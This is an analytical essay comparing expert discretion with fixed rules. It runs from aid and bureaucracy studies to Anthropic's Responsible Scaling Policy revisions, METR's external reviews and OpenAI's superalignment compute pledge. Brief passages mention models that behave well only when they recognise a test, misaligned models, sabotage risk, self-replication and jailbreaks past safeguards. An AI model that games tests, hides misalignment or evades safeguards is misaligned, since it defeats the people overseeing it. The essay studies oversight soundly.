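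The agencies or their evaluators had rated each project after it ended, and Honig put the ratings on a scale from 1 to 6. He measured each country's unpredictability with the State Fragility Index, which runs from 0 (most stable) to 25. He used international surveys of donors to score each agency's autonomy between 0 and 1. An agency scores higher if, for example, its spending is predictable and it lets recipient governments handle purchasing. Britain's aid ministry at the time, the Department for International Development (DFID), scored 0.80, the second highest of 33 agencies. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) scored 0.36 and came 30th.

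Ratings fell as countries became less stable, but they fell less for agencies with more autonomy. In Honig's main regression, each extra point of fragility changes a project's expected rating by

−0.170 + 0.205 × autonomy

The least autonomous of the nine agencies scored 0.56 for autonomy, which implies that its project scores fall by about 0.055 for each point of fragility. Nigeria is ten points more fragile than Armenia, so that agency's projects would score about 0.55 lower in Nigeria, while DFID's would score only 0.06 lower. The gap narrows when the regression compares only projects of the same narrow type, with predicted losses of about 0.49 for the least autonomous agency and 0.22 for DFID.

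The benefit of autonomy also depended on whether outsiders could check the results. *Navigation by Judgment* (Honig 2014), an earlier version of the research, found that the benefit was concentrated in work such as helping a ministry run itself better. Autonomy mattered much less in work such as road building, where results are easy to verify.

Two projects in South Africa show how a target can hinder aid work. USAID and DFID both wanted municipal governments to manage their money better. USAID mostly sent trainers for a day at a time and counted how many people attended. The counts were accurate, but people who worked on the project thought the training achieved little. DFID placed advisers in municipal offices for two to three years and let them set their own goals. The results were patchy but better. In Liberia, DFID's staff realised that the wrong people were running a new finance office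 at the health ministry, and had them replaced before anyone could have measured the office's performance.

Discretion also affects how much people try to find out. Aghion and Tirole predicted that subordinates who can't act on information won't collect it. One USAID employee told Honig that hardly any of her colleagues got to know the country outside the embassy, because they couldn't have used what they learned.

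Honig doesn't recommend autonomy everywhere. In a lecture on the research in *Navigation by Judgment*, Honig (2019) compared four pairs of USAID and DFID projects. He concluded from the most predictable and verifiable pair, on health in South Africa, that an agency can have too much discretion. The international development news site Devex reported that he told an audience in Brussels the answer was "horses for courses".

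The main weakness of the study is that agencies produced many of the ratings themselves. An agency that rates all its projects generously doesn't distort the result, because Honig compares each agency's projects only with one another, though this also means he can't tell from the ratings which agency did best. The result would be wrong, however, if staff with more freedom were especially generous about projects in chaotic countries. The pattern held when Honig allowed for who had carried out each evaluation. He also rated about a dozen World Bank projects from archived documents without knowing the official scores, and his scores were never more than one point away from them. That is reassuring, but one point is nearly twice the predicted gap of 0.55 between Armenia and Nigeria for the least autonomous agency.

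USAID gave its projects no overall rating, so it isn't among the nine agencies, and neither are any of the ten agencies with the least autonomy. The comparison between USAID and DFID therefore depends on interviews and case studies. The autonomy score is also indirect, because an agency that lets a government do its own purchasing doesn't necessarily let its own staff make decisions. However, when Honig asked 28 aid experts about field offices, their answers matched the score fairly well. *Choices, choices*, a blog post from the International Growth Centre, points out that Honig's argument assumes motivated staff.

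### Civil servants in Nigeria and Ghana

Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, used a more independent measure of success. Engineers from outside Nigeria's civil service had assessed how complete each of 4,700 public projects was. Rasul and Rogger compared these assessments with a survey of how the responsible organisations managed their staff, scoring each organisation on autonomy (how far ordinary officials could influence decisions) and separately on monitoring and incentives.

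In the working-paper version of *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, organisations one standard deviation above the average on autonomy, a fairly typical distance from it, had a completion rate about 18% higher, while those one standard deviation above the average on monitoring and incentives had a rate 14% lower. These differences matter because 38% of the projects never started.

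The researchers suggest two reasons why incentives were associated with worse results. The first is that officials had several tasks and the incentives encouraged the wrong ones, much as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The second is that rewards depended partly on subjective assessments, which can lead officials to put effort into impressing their superiors. The study is therefore weak evidence against numerical targets in particular, since some of the incentives associated with poor results relied on superiors' judgment.

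A larger problem is that the study shows only a correlation, and Rasul (2017) describes the Nigerian results as "robust partial correlations". Managers may monitor staff closely because their projects are already failing, and leave them alone when the work is going well. Rasul, Rogger and Williams, in *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, found the same pattern in 3,600 projects in Ghana, so the Nigerian result is unlikely to be a fluke. But Ghanaian managers could also have been reacting to failure, so the second study doesn't settle whether close monitoring causes failure or results from it.

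### An experiment with purchasing officers in Pakistan

An experiment can test the effect of discretion directly, because the researchers decide who gets more of it. For *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best and colleagues worked with the government of Punjab and 600 officers in 26 districts who buy everyday supplies for public offices. A separate official, the monitor, normally has to approve each purchase. The researchers gave some officers more authority to buy without the monitor's approval, offered others a bonus for good performance, gave a third group both, and changed nothing for the rest.

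Officers with more autonomy paid 9% less for what they bought, with no drop in quality. People who think officials will waste or steal money unless someone checks them first would have expected prices to rise.

Autonomy reduced prices more in districts where the monitor tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Bandiera and colleagues found that the bonus had little effect overall but worked where the monitor was prompt, probably because officers there could get better prices by trying harder, while officers waiting for a signature could do little to earn a bonus. Before giving staff more freedom or stronger incentives, an organisation therefore needs to know whether the problem lies with them or with the people who check their work.

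This is the strongest of the three studies that favour discretion, but applying it to safety requires care. Autonomy in Punjab meant going ahead without someone else's approval. The closest equivalent at an AI company is a product team that can release a model without asking the safety staff. Rasul and Rogger counted finished projects as successes, but a safety reviewer sometimes does her job best by stopping a project. These results are a good reason to let people who know the work decide how to do it, but they offer little help in deciding who should have the authority to stop it.

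The experiment also couldn't show the effects of permanent autonomy. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the research, notes that greater freedom might attract dishonest people to the job, and recommends rigorous audits after purchases. An audit can catch an officer who overpays for printer paper, and the government loses only a little money in the meantime. Audits are a much weaker safeguard against an AI release that could do irreversible harm.

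### Managers who overruled a hiring test

The evidence from hiring points the other way. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could overrule the test's recommendation. The firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, so the researchers could compare locations that had it with those that didn't yet. They measured success mainly by how long new employees stayed, which matters in jobs with high turnover. Employees hired with the test stayed about 15% longer.

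The researchers then asked whether managers improved on the test when they overruled it. Among managers with similar applicants, those who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. They should have made better hires if managers mostly overruled the test because they had better information. For example, a manager might know from an interview that an applicant with a mediocre score was unusually reliable. Hoffman and colleagues infer that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, even if they sometimes have better information.

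The firms didn't assign exceptions at random, so something else about those managers or their workplaces could explain part of the difference. Length of employment is also a crude measure of a good hire, although the researchers checked hourly output at the firms that recorded it and thought it unlikely that managers were trading shorter stays for better work. The finding is an average, so a few managers may have made good exceptions, and a firm that kept records could identify them and let only them overrule the test.

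### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists had been comparing experts with formulas for decades before this. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl distinguished clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the facts in her head, from statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula combines them, usually with weights calculated from past cases. The distinction concerns only how the information is combined, so a formula can include an interviewer's ratings. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods, and the formula did at least as well in nearly all of them.

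In a 2000 meta-analysis, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies comparing experts' predictions about health and human behaviour with those made by formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and experts in 6–16%. In the rest, the two were about equally good. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas, and experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

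Meehl himself described when an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg. Nobody should trust that prediction, because the formula doesn't account for the broken leg. But people find such exceptions too easily, and the hiring managers may each have believed they had spotted one.

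Overall accuracy can also be the wrong measure. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) looked at doctors and formulas diagnosing the same patients. It attributes the differences between them mostly to how readily each method calls someone ill, and concludes that the better choice depends on how bad each kind of error is. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, ten are ill. A rule flags 20 patients, including nine of the ill ones, while a doctor flags 12, including eight. The doctor is right about 94 patients and the rule about 88. But if missing an illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the rule is the better choice, because its one miss and 11 false alarms do as much harm as 21 false alarms, while the doctor's two misses and four false alarms do as much as 24. The same reasoning applies to an AI company choosing between a strict test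 and a tester who is right more often but misses more dangerous models.

A statistical formula also needs past cases with known outcomes. A hospital can calculate weights from thousands of former patients, but an AI company has no past catastrophes to learn from, so the research since Meehl doesn't support every numerical limit. A company that chooses a figure without such data, as xAI seems to have done with its 50% limit on lying, is still relying on expert judgment, but exercising it in advance.

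### When intuition deserves trust

In 2009 two psychologists tried to explain why research on experts had produced such different results. Daniel Kahneman was known for his work on errors of judgment. Gary Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, whose hunches were often right. They expected to disagree, but Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reached a shared answer. Whether someone's intuition deserves trust depends on two conditions:

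- **A regular environment:** what the expert can observe has to be reliably connected with what happens next.
- **A chance to learn:** the expert needs long practice and prompt, clear feedback on whether she was right.

Confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself.

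These conditions explain much of the evidence. Collins observes in *Expertise* that most fields in which simple formulas beat experts lacked either reliable signs or good feedback, and that recruiters typically don't see how their choices turn out. Even a manager who follows her hires' careers never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. By contrast, a purchasing officer in Punjab buys similar goods repeatedly and learns the price each time.

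Honig found that judgment was most valuable in unpredictable countries, which seems harder to reconcile with the idea that good judgment needs a regular environment. But a country can be unpredictable for headquarters and still make sense to someone who lives there. In one of his examples, an agency plans a training programme with a youth minister, who then falls out with the prime minister. A plan made a year ahead couldn't have allowed for this, but a well-informed person in the capital might see it coming and start working with career officials who will outlast the minister. A regular environment can also involve a lot of luck, as in poker, where good players still learn which moves improve their chances. Honig also compared field staff's judgment with targets set at headquarters, so the staff didn't have to be very good judges to do better.

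### Which AI safety judgments meet the conditions

Kahneman and Klein didn't test their conditions on AI safety staff, but it is possible to ask how well common safety judgments meet them.

| Judgment | Are there reliable signs? | When do people learn whether they were right? |
|---|---|---|
| Will this jailbreak get past the safeguards? | Yes | Within minutes |
| Is this new version behaving oddly? | Often, if it resembles earlier versions | Days or weeks after release |
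| Is this customer planning an attack? | Sometimes | Often never |
| Is the model behaving well only because it recognises a test? | Few, and the model may hide them | Possibly never |
| How likely is this release to lead to a catastrophe? | Nobody knows which signs are reliable | Never, or too late |

Spotting odd behaviour is one of the better uses of discretion. Testers can talk to many versions of a model, and users will soon complain about a problem the company missed, as they did after OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. But Larrick and Feiler stress in *Expertise in Decision Making* that feedback has to be accurate as well as immediate, and companies only get feedback from users on the models they release. If a company holds a model back because a tester objects, nobody finds out how users would have reacted, so the tester can't learn whether her warning was a false alarm.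 Recruiters likewise never find out how the applicants they turned away would have done in the job.

A company could fill part of this gap by continuing to investigate models it has held back. It could also plant flaws in some test versions and record who finds them, so that it knows whose unease to take seriously. It could log each time someone overrules a threshold and check later whether the exceptions turned out well. The results would apply only to the skill tested. For example, someone who is good at noticing that a model has changed may be no better than her colleagues at predicting how the change will affect users.

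Estimating the chance of a catastrophe meets neither condition. People who assess catastrophic AI risk can't learn from their mistakes as the crew of an aircraft carrier can, and long-range forecasts are often poor even when the outcome eventually becomes known. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts over nearly two decades, and found that as a group they failed to beat simple rules that extended past trends.

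The studies in this section measure project ratings, completed projects, prices, length of employment and diagnoses, all of which occur often enough to average. None of the studies concerns rare disasters, and an average can hide a small chance of one. Suppose an experiment like the one in Punjab gave 300 officers more autonomy, and this created a 1 in 1,000 chance that each would commit a fraud large enough to wipe out all the savings. There would be a 74% chance that no officer committed such a fraud, in which case the experiment would look like a complete success.

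Poor intuition about catastrophes doesn't make a numerical target any better, because setting the target requires evidence about the same unknown risk. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, meaning judgments that come to mind without deliberate reasoning, but an expert can also write out her argument step by step so that other people can check the evidence and challenge the weak points. Some steps, such as whether a safeguard stops a known jailbreak, can be tested within minutes. Others will still depend on someone's guess, but colleagues can see which ones.

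## Anthropic's capability thresholds: from preset tests to argued judgment

When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it promised to run particular tests at fixed intervals and to strengthen its safeguards if a model did too well on them. Now, after eight revisions, its staff write arguments from mixed evidence about whether AI has crossed a threshold, and its leaders decide whether those arguments are good enough.

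### The testing rules of 2023

The original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place. It called each set an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 was for the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for the first seriously dangerous ones. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explains that it deliberately left the later levels largely undefined because it was hard to say what safeguards models several generations away would need.

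Anthropic had to test its models every three months. Testers had to use 1% of compute for elicitation, drawing out what a model can do, for instance with extra training or better prompts. They also had to leave a sixfold buffer between the model and the threshold, measured in effective compute, which combines the computing used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. Anthropic also retested whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, so a model with that buffer shouldn't have been able to cross the threshold between two tests.

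Anthropic dropped all three rules in October 2024. It gives its reasons in the changelog of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Old rule | Replacement | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test every three months | Test after six months of improvements to a trained model | Teams were putting frequent tests ahead of thorough ones and better methods |
| Use 1% of compute for elicitation | Match the effort that a real attacker would probably make | Specific methods go out of date as research advances |
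| Keep a sixfold buffer | Estimate informally how further scaling and research will affect the results | The science of testing was too immature to say how large the buffer should be |

These reasons are plausible. A fixed interval favours a hurried test over a thorough one that finishes late, and nobody could confidently predict the capabilities of a model with six times the effective compute.

However, Anthropic had also just fallen short of two of the three rules. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that in one domain it hadn't designed them to establish the sixfold buffer. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as giving a model several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance.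 A three-day delay is trivial, but Anthropic could only catch it because the policy contained a number. As with xAI's limit on lying, removing the number makes a breach harder to notice.

### From a test score to a written case

The larger change in October 2024 was that staff had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold, using whatever evidence was most informative, rather than let preset tests settle the question. Anthropic argued that preset tests could miss new risks or give warnings too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

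A written case can include something a tester noticed that no preset test covers. It also lets a colleague who wants to release the model explain away a worrying test score.

In the same revision, Anthropic used its discretion to loosen a requirement. Under the original policy, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic turned this into a checkpoint that prompted only further testing and faster preparation, because it no longer thought such abilities, at the levels it had first considered, called for ASL-3.

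Under the new approach, Anthropic had to act as if a model had crossed a threshold unless staff could show that it was far enough away. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, NASA had in effect asked worried engineers to prove that the shuttle would fail.

### Activating ASL-3

This default mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, though it hadn't shown that it had. Anthropic later said that its models had enough biological knowledge to pass most of the quick and easy tests, so it couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a large trial in which people did real laboratory work, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful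 models are available by the time they finish.

The ASL-3 protections included classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous content. They also included tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic says it introduced these protections at reasonable cost and that the policy led it to build better classifiers.

Anthropic had made the security standard slightly easier to meet earlier that month. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model. This reasoning may well be right, but the timing makes it hard to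 tell whether Anthropic made the change because of its assessment of the threat or because of the deadline.

Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act as well. But it acted before the evidence was clear, and found that its own uncertainty made its case weak.

### Rewriting the threshold for automated research

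Anthropic has had even more trouble defining when AI is speeding up AI research dangerously. It worries that faster research could bring all the other dangers before safeguards are ready. It has reworded this definition repeatedly, including in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026).

| Version | Date | What counts as crossing the threshold |
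|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two levels: AI can fully automate entry-level research work, or can dramatically speed up effective scaling |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | As before, but Anthropic makes clear that capabilities must improve twice as fast, not that researchers must be twice as productive |
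| 3.4 | July 2026 | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles in a way that plausibly owes much to automation and seems likely to accelerate further |

In the current version, "double the rate of progress" means making as much progress in one year as Anthropic would otherwise make in two. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, effective compute grows 9-fold. Two years bring 81-fold growth (9 × 9), which a company at double speed would achieve in one. Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily be enough to double progress, because they also need computing power for their experiments.

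Anthropic has to compare the new pace of progress both with the pace it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. In July it also addressed cases where AI speeds up research while other sources of progress decline. If progress would have fallen to half its old pace but AI restores it, Anthropic wouldn't consider the threshold crossed, even though AI has doubled the pace, because there is less reason to expect progress to keep accelerating. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

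Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The February 2026 version covered AI that could "significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams. Since May, the threshold has required that the AI be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts such a team would otherwise need. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. Without the rewording, the models might therefore have met the threshold. This isn't certain, because the old version required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while the new one requires only comparable damage.

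### Sixteen employees and one question

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests no longer showed how close the model was to automating entry-level research. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It decided that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the one its policy would have required if the model had crossed it.

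Later that month Anthropic published its first Risk Report, a roughly 100-page document on the dangers of its models and the measures against them. It must now publish one every three to six months. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows how much the conclusion about automated research depended on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

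Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and expected Anthropic to correct this.

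The follow-up with five of the 16 employees could only make the model look less capable, because nobody would have found out if any of the other 11 had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it received only summaries of the conversations. The answer options were a bigger problem, because if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been a unanimous "unlikely". The survey's introduction also described it as a way of ruling the threshold in or out, and the table with the key question was about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.

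METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, the Anthropic employees had little chance to learn from feedback, because none of them had seen an AI replace a colleague.

METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it relied largely on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic didn't have the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had asked too narrow a question, because progress could accelerate dramatically without full automation if AI carried out all the experiments and humans only chose the direction of research.

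### When the measured pace is close to double

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic again concluded that AI hadn't doubled the pace of progress, but said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, as SiliconANGLE reported. Citing recent cybersecurity incidents, it also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plan to release a powerful internal model, but wasn't slowing development broadly.

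METR reviewed the research section with access to a private version. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article whose byline also lists a bot, that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Still, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold by July.

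METR also spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This was its main estimate, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI.

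The plausible values for the speed-up run from 1.5 to 2.8, so it is hard to tell whether it has passed the threshold of 2. The estimate also depends on the baseline and on which models are included. If AI had already sped up progress by 10% before October 2025, the speed-up compared with no AI would be 1.9 × 1.1, or about 2.1. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an earlier Anthropic system card had put the figure at about 1.7, and adding recent unreleased models raised it to 1.9. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

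Anthropic again relied partly on staff opinion. In informal polls and interviews, employees using its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that is even roughly right, it shows why the policy distinguishes productivity from progress, since capabilities were improving only about twice as fast. Given the earlier trial with programmers, though, the estimate may be far too high.

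Anthropic changed its position within days of METR's report. In early November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors that it might soon meet the threshold but hadn't designated any current model as exceeding it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. On 10 November, Zinner reports, it filed an amendment stating that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, it had written in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because the policy lets Anthropic act on an acceleration it expects as well as one it observes.

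Acting on expectations makes sense when measurements arrive late. Benchmark scores can't show that research has sped up until it has produced a better model, and Anthropic told investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. But a forecast is harder to check than a score, and Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

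It is also unclear what the finding changes. The policy requires a full external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research, but the November finding rests on future models, not current ones. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

### What the reviewers were allowed to publish

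External review is the main check on this kind of judgment, and Anthropic has gradually loosened its control over that review. In the spring, Anthropic could veto METR's review altogether, though it neither did so nor redacted anything. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under a similar veto in October. They based it only on the internal report and made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic, but didn't change their conclusions.

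For the November investigation, Anthropic gave METR much more access but kept the right to redact non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one. Because of the redactions, readers can learn what METR concluded but mostly have to trust its reasons.

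Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an external review since April 2026. It hadn't demanded one for the August report, and Zvi Mowshowitz thought in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it should at least do so next time.

### Karnofsky on costly thresholds

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who advocated the 2026 rewrite, defends the move away from binding thresholds because he says they put pressure on the people who assess risk. If crossing a threshold means the company must stop work, perhaps for years, staff have a strong reason to conclude that a model hasn't crossed it. Without lying, they can respond to ambiguous evidence by asking for one more test, or by contacting only the colleagues whose answers look alarming. Removing the automatic requirement to stop may make assessments more honest.

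Anthropic's history fits this argument fairly well. It activated ASL-3 on uncertain evidence when the protections were practical. The later levels might have been impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also declared that it had met the research threshold only after dropping its general promise to stop. But there are few cases, and other explanations are possible. The acceleration had become much clearer by November, and a company selling shares can face legal trouble if it misleads investors about a major risk.

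One objection is that the same commercial pressure affects the decision about what to do next. An employee who no longer has to deny that a model is dangerous can admit it and then find a reason to proceed. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about the August Risk Report, saying that Anthropic several times essentially conceded his objections without changing its conclusions. Similarly, the NASA manager responsible for the launch constraint on the shuttle's booster seals acknowledged the problem and waived the constraint six times.

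Which pressure does more damage depends on how people behave. Nobody has data on this, so the percentages here are hypothetical. Suppose a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Under a binding rule, staff admit this 30% of the time and the company then always stops, so it stops in 30% of cases. Under a flexible policy, staff admit it 90% of the time, but the company stops after only a fifth of those admissions, which is 18% of all cases. If it stopped after two fifths of them, it would stop in 36% of cases, and the flexible policy would do better. An honest admission also has some value even if the company carries on, because governments, employees and competitors can respond to it.

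Anthropic responds to the objection by publishing its reasoning and inviting outside criticism. It also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when it thinks its own models add little to the danger from competitors' models. This makes poor reasoning easier to notice, but critics still can't make the company stop.

### The dropped promise to pause

Before 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this general commitment in version 3.0, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

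Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two cases. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It would then delay until its own measures match theirs. One careless competitor close to the frontier is enough to prevent both conditions from applying, and that is also when a race is most dangerous.

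GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, worries in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, as Anthropic did. It also notes that these still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. But on balance it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. It thinks whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how competitors react.

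Mowshowitz was more critical when the new version appeared. He gave Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its promise to stop, but argued that people had relied on that promise and that breaking it made future cooperation harder, with Anthropic and between companies and governments. Someone might have joined the company, or defended it in public, because of the promise. Karnofsky essentially replies to such criticism that the old approach was a mistake and that keeping it would distort decisions without making the world safer. That is a reason to change the policy, but it doesn't help people who acted on the earlier version.

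The old promise was also weaker than many people assumed. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 revision, quotes a footnote in which Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 version made this exception the general approach. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but that freedom is not a commitment outsiders can hold it to.

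### Who decides, and how staff can object

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on a Risk Report, unless the report's argument relies heavily on marginal risk, in which case the board and the Trust must approve it. The two executives also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. They can therefore propose a new definition of a threshold as well as judge whether a model has crossed it. The Trust must approve the choice of external reviewers, who check the two executives' judgment.

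Employees can criticise a draft Risk Report, and their comments go to the two executives before the decision and to the board and the Trust afterwards. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the final report without redactions. Anthropic then decided that some of the information was too sensitive to share that widely. Now at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions.

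Staff who think the company has broken the policy can report it anonymously. They can choose among several recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and can go to a board member if the complaint is about the officer. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect people who report and to update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

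These channels work best when someone has broken a clear rule. In 2024, an employee could easily have reported that a test was three days late. It is much harder to report a breach when an employee thinks the pace of progress has doubled but her superiors think it has risen by 90%, because the policy leaves that judgment to them. An outside firm checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were right.

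## Dated and budgeted safety goals: OpenAI's compute pledge and Anthropic's Roadmap

It is easier to check whether a company has met a deadline or devoted a promised amount of resources than whether AI has doubled the pace of research. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling future AI. Anthropic has published safety goals with deadlines since February 2026. Both companies' targets are for the safety work itself, and missing them doesn't stop a release.

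### A fifth of which computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team led by the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

The announcement contains two versions of the pledge. In the first, which also introduces the team, OpenAI is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". In the second, OpenAI spreads the 20% "over the next four years" and devotes it to the general problem of aligning such systems, which it expected many teams to work on. In neither version does OpenAI specify how much computing power it had secured, a yearly schedule, or what work would count toward the pledge.

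These gaps make a large difference. Suppose OpenAI had enough chips in July 2023 for 100 units of computing a year, and its capacity then doubled every year. Over four years it would have a total of 1,500 units (100 + 200 + 400 + 800).

| Reading of the pledge | Units for alignment over four years | Share of all computing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything OpenAI has each year | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 capacity each year | 80 | About 5% |
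| 5% of the July 2023 capacity each year | 20 | About 1% |

The words "to date" rule out the first reading, though many people understood the pledge that way. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article, quotes a source who said that the team never learned which of the other two readings applied. The source said OpenAI could even have meant to provide 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

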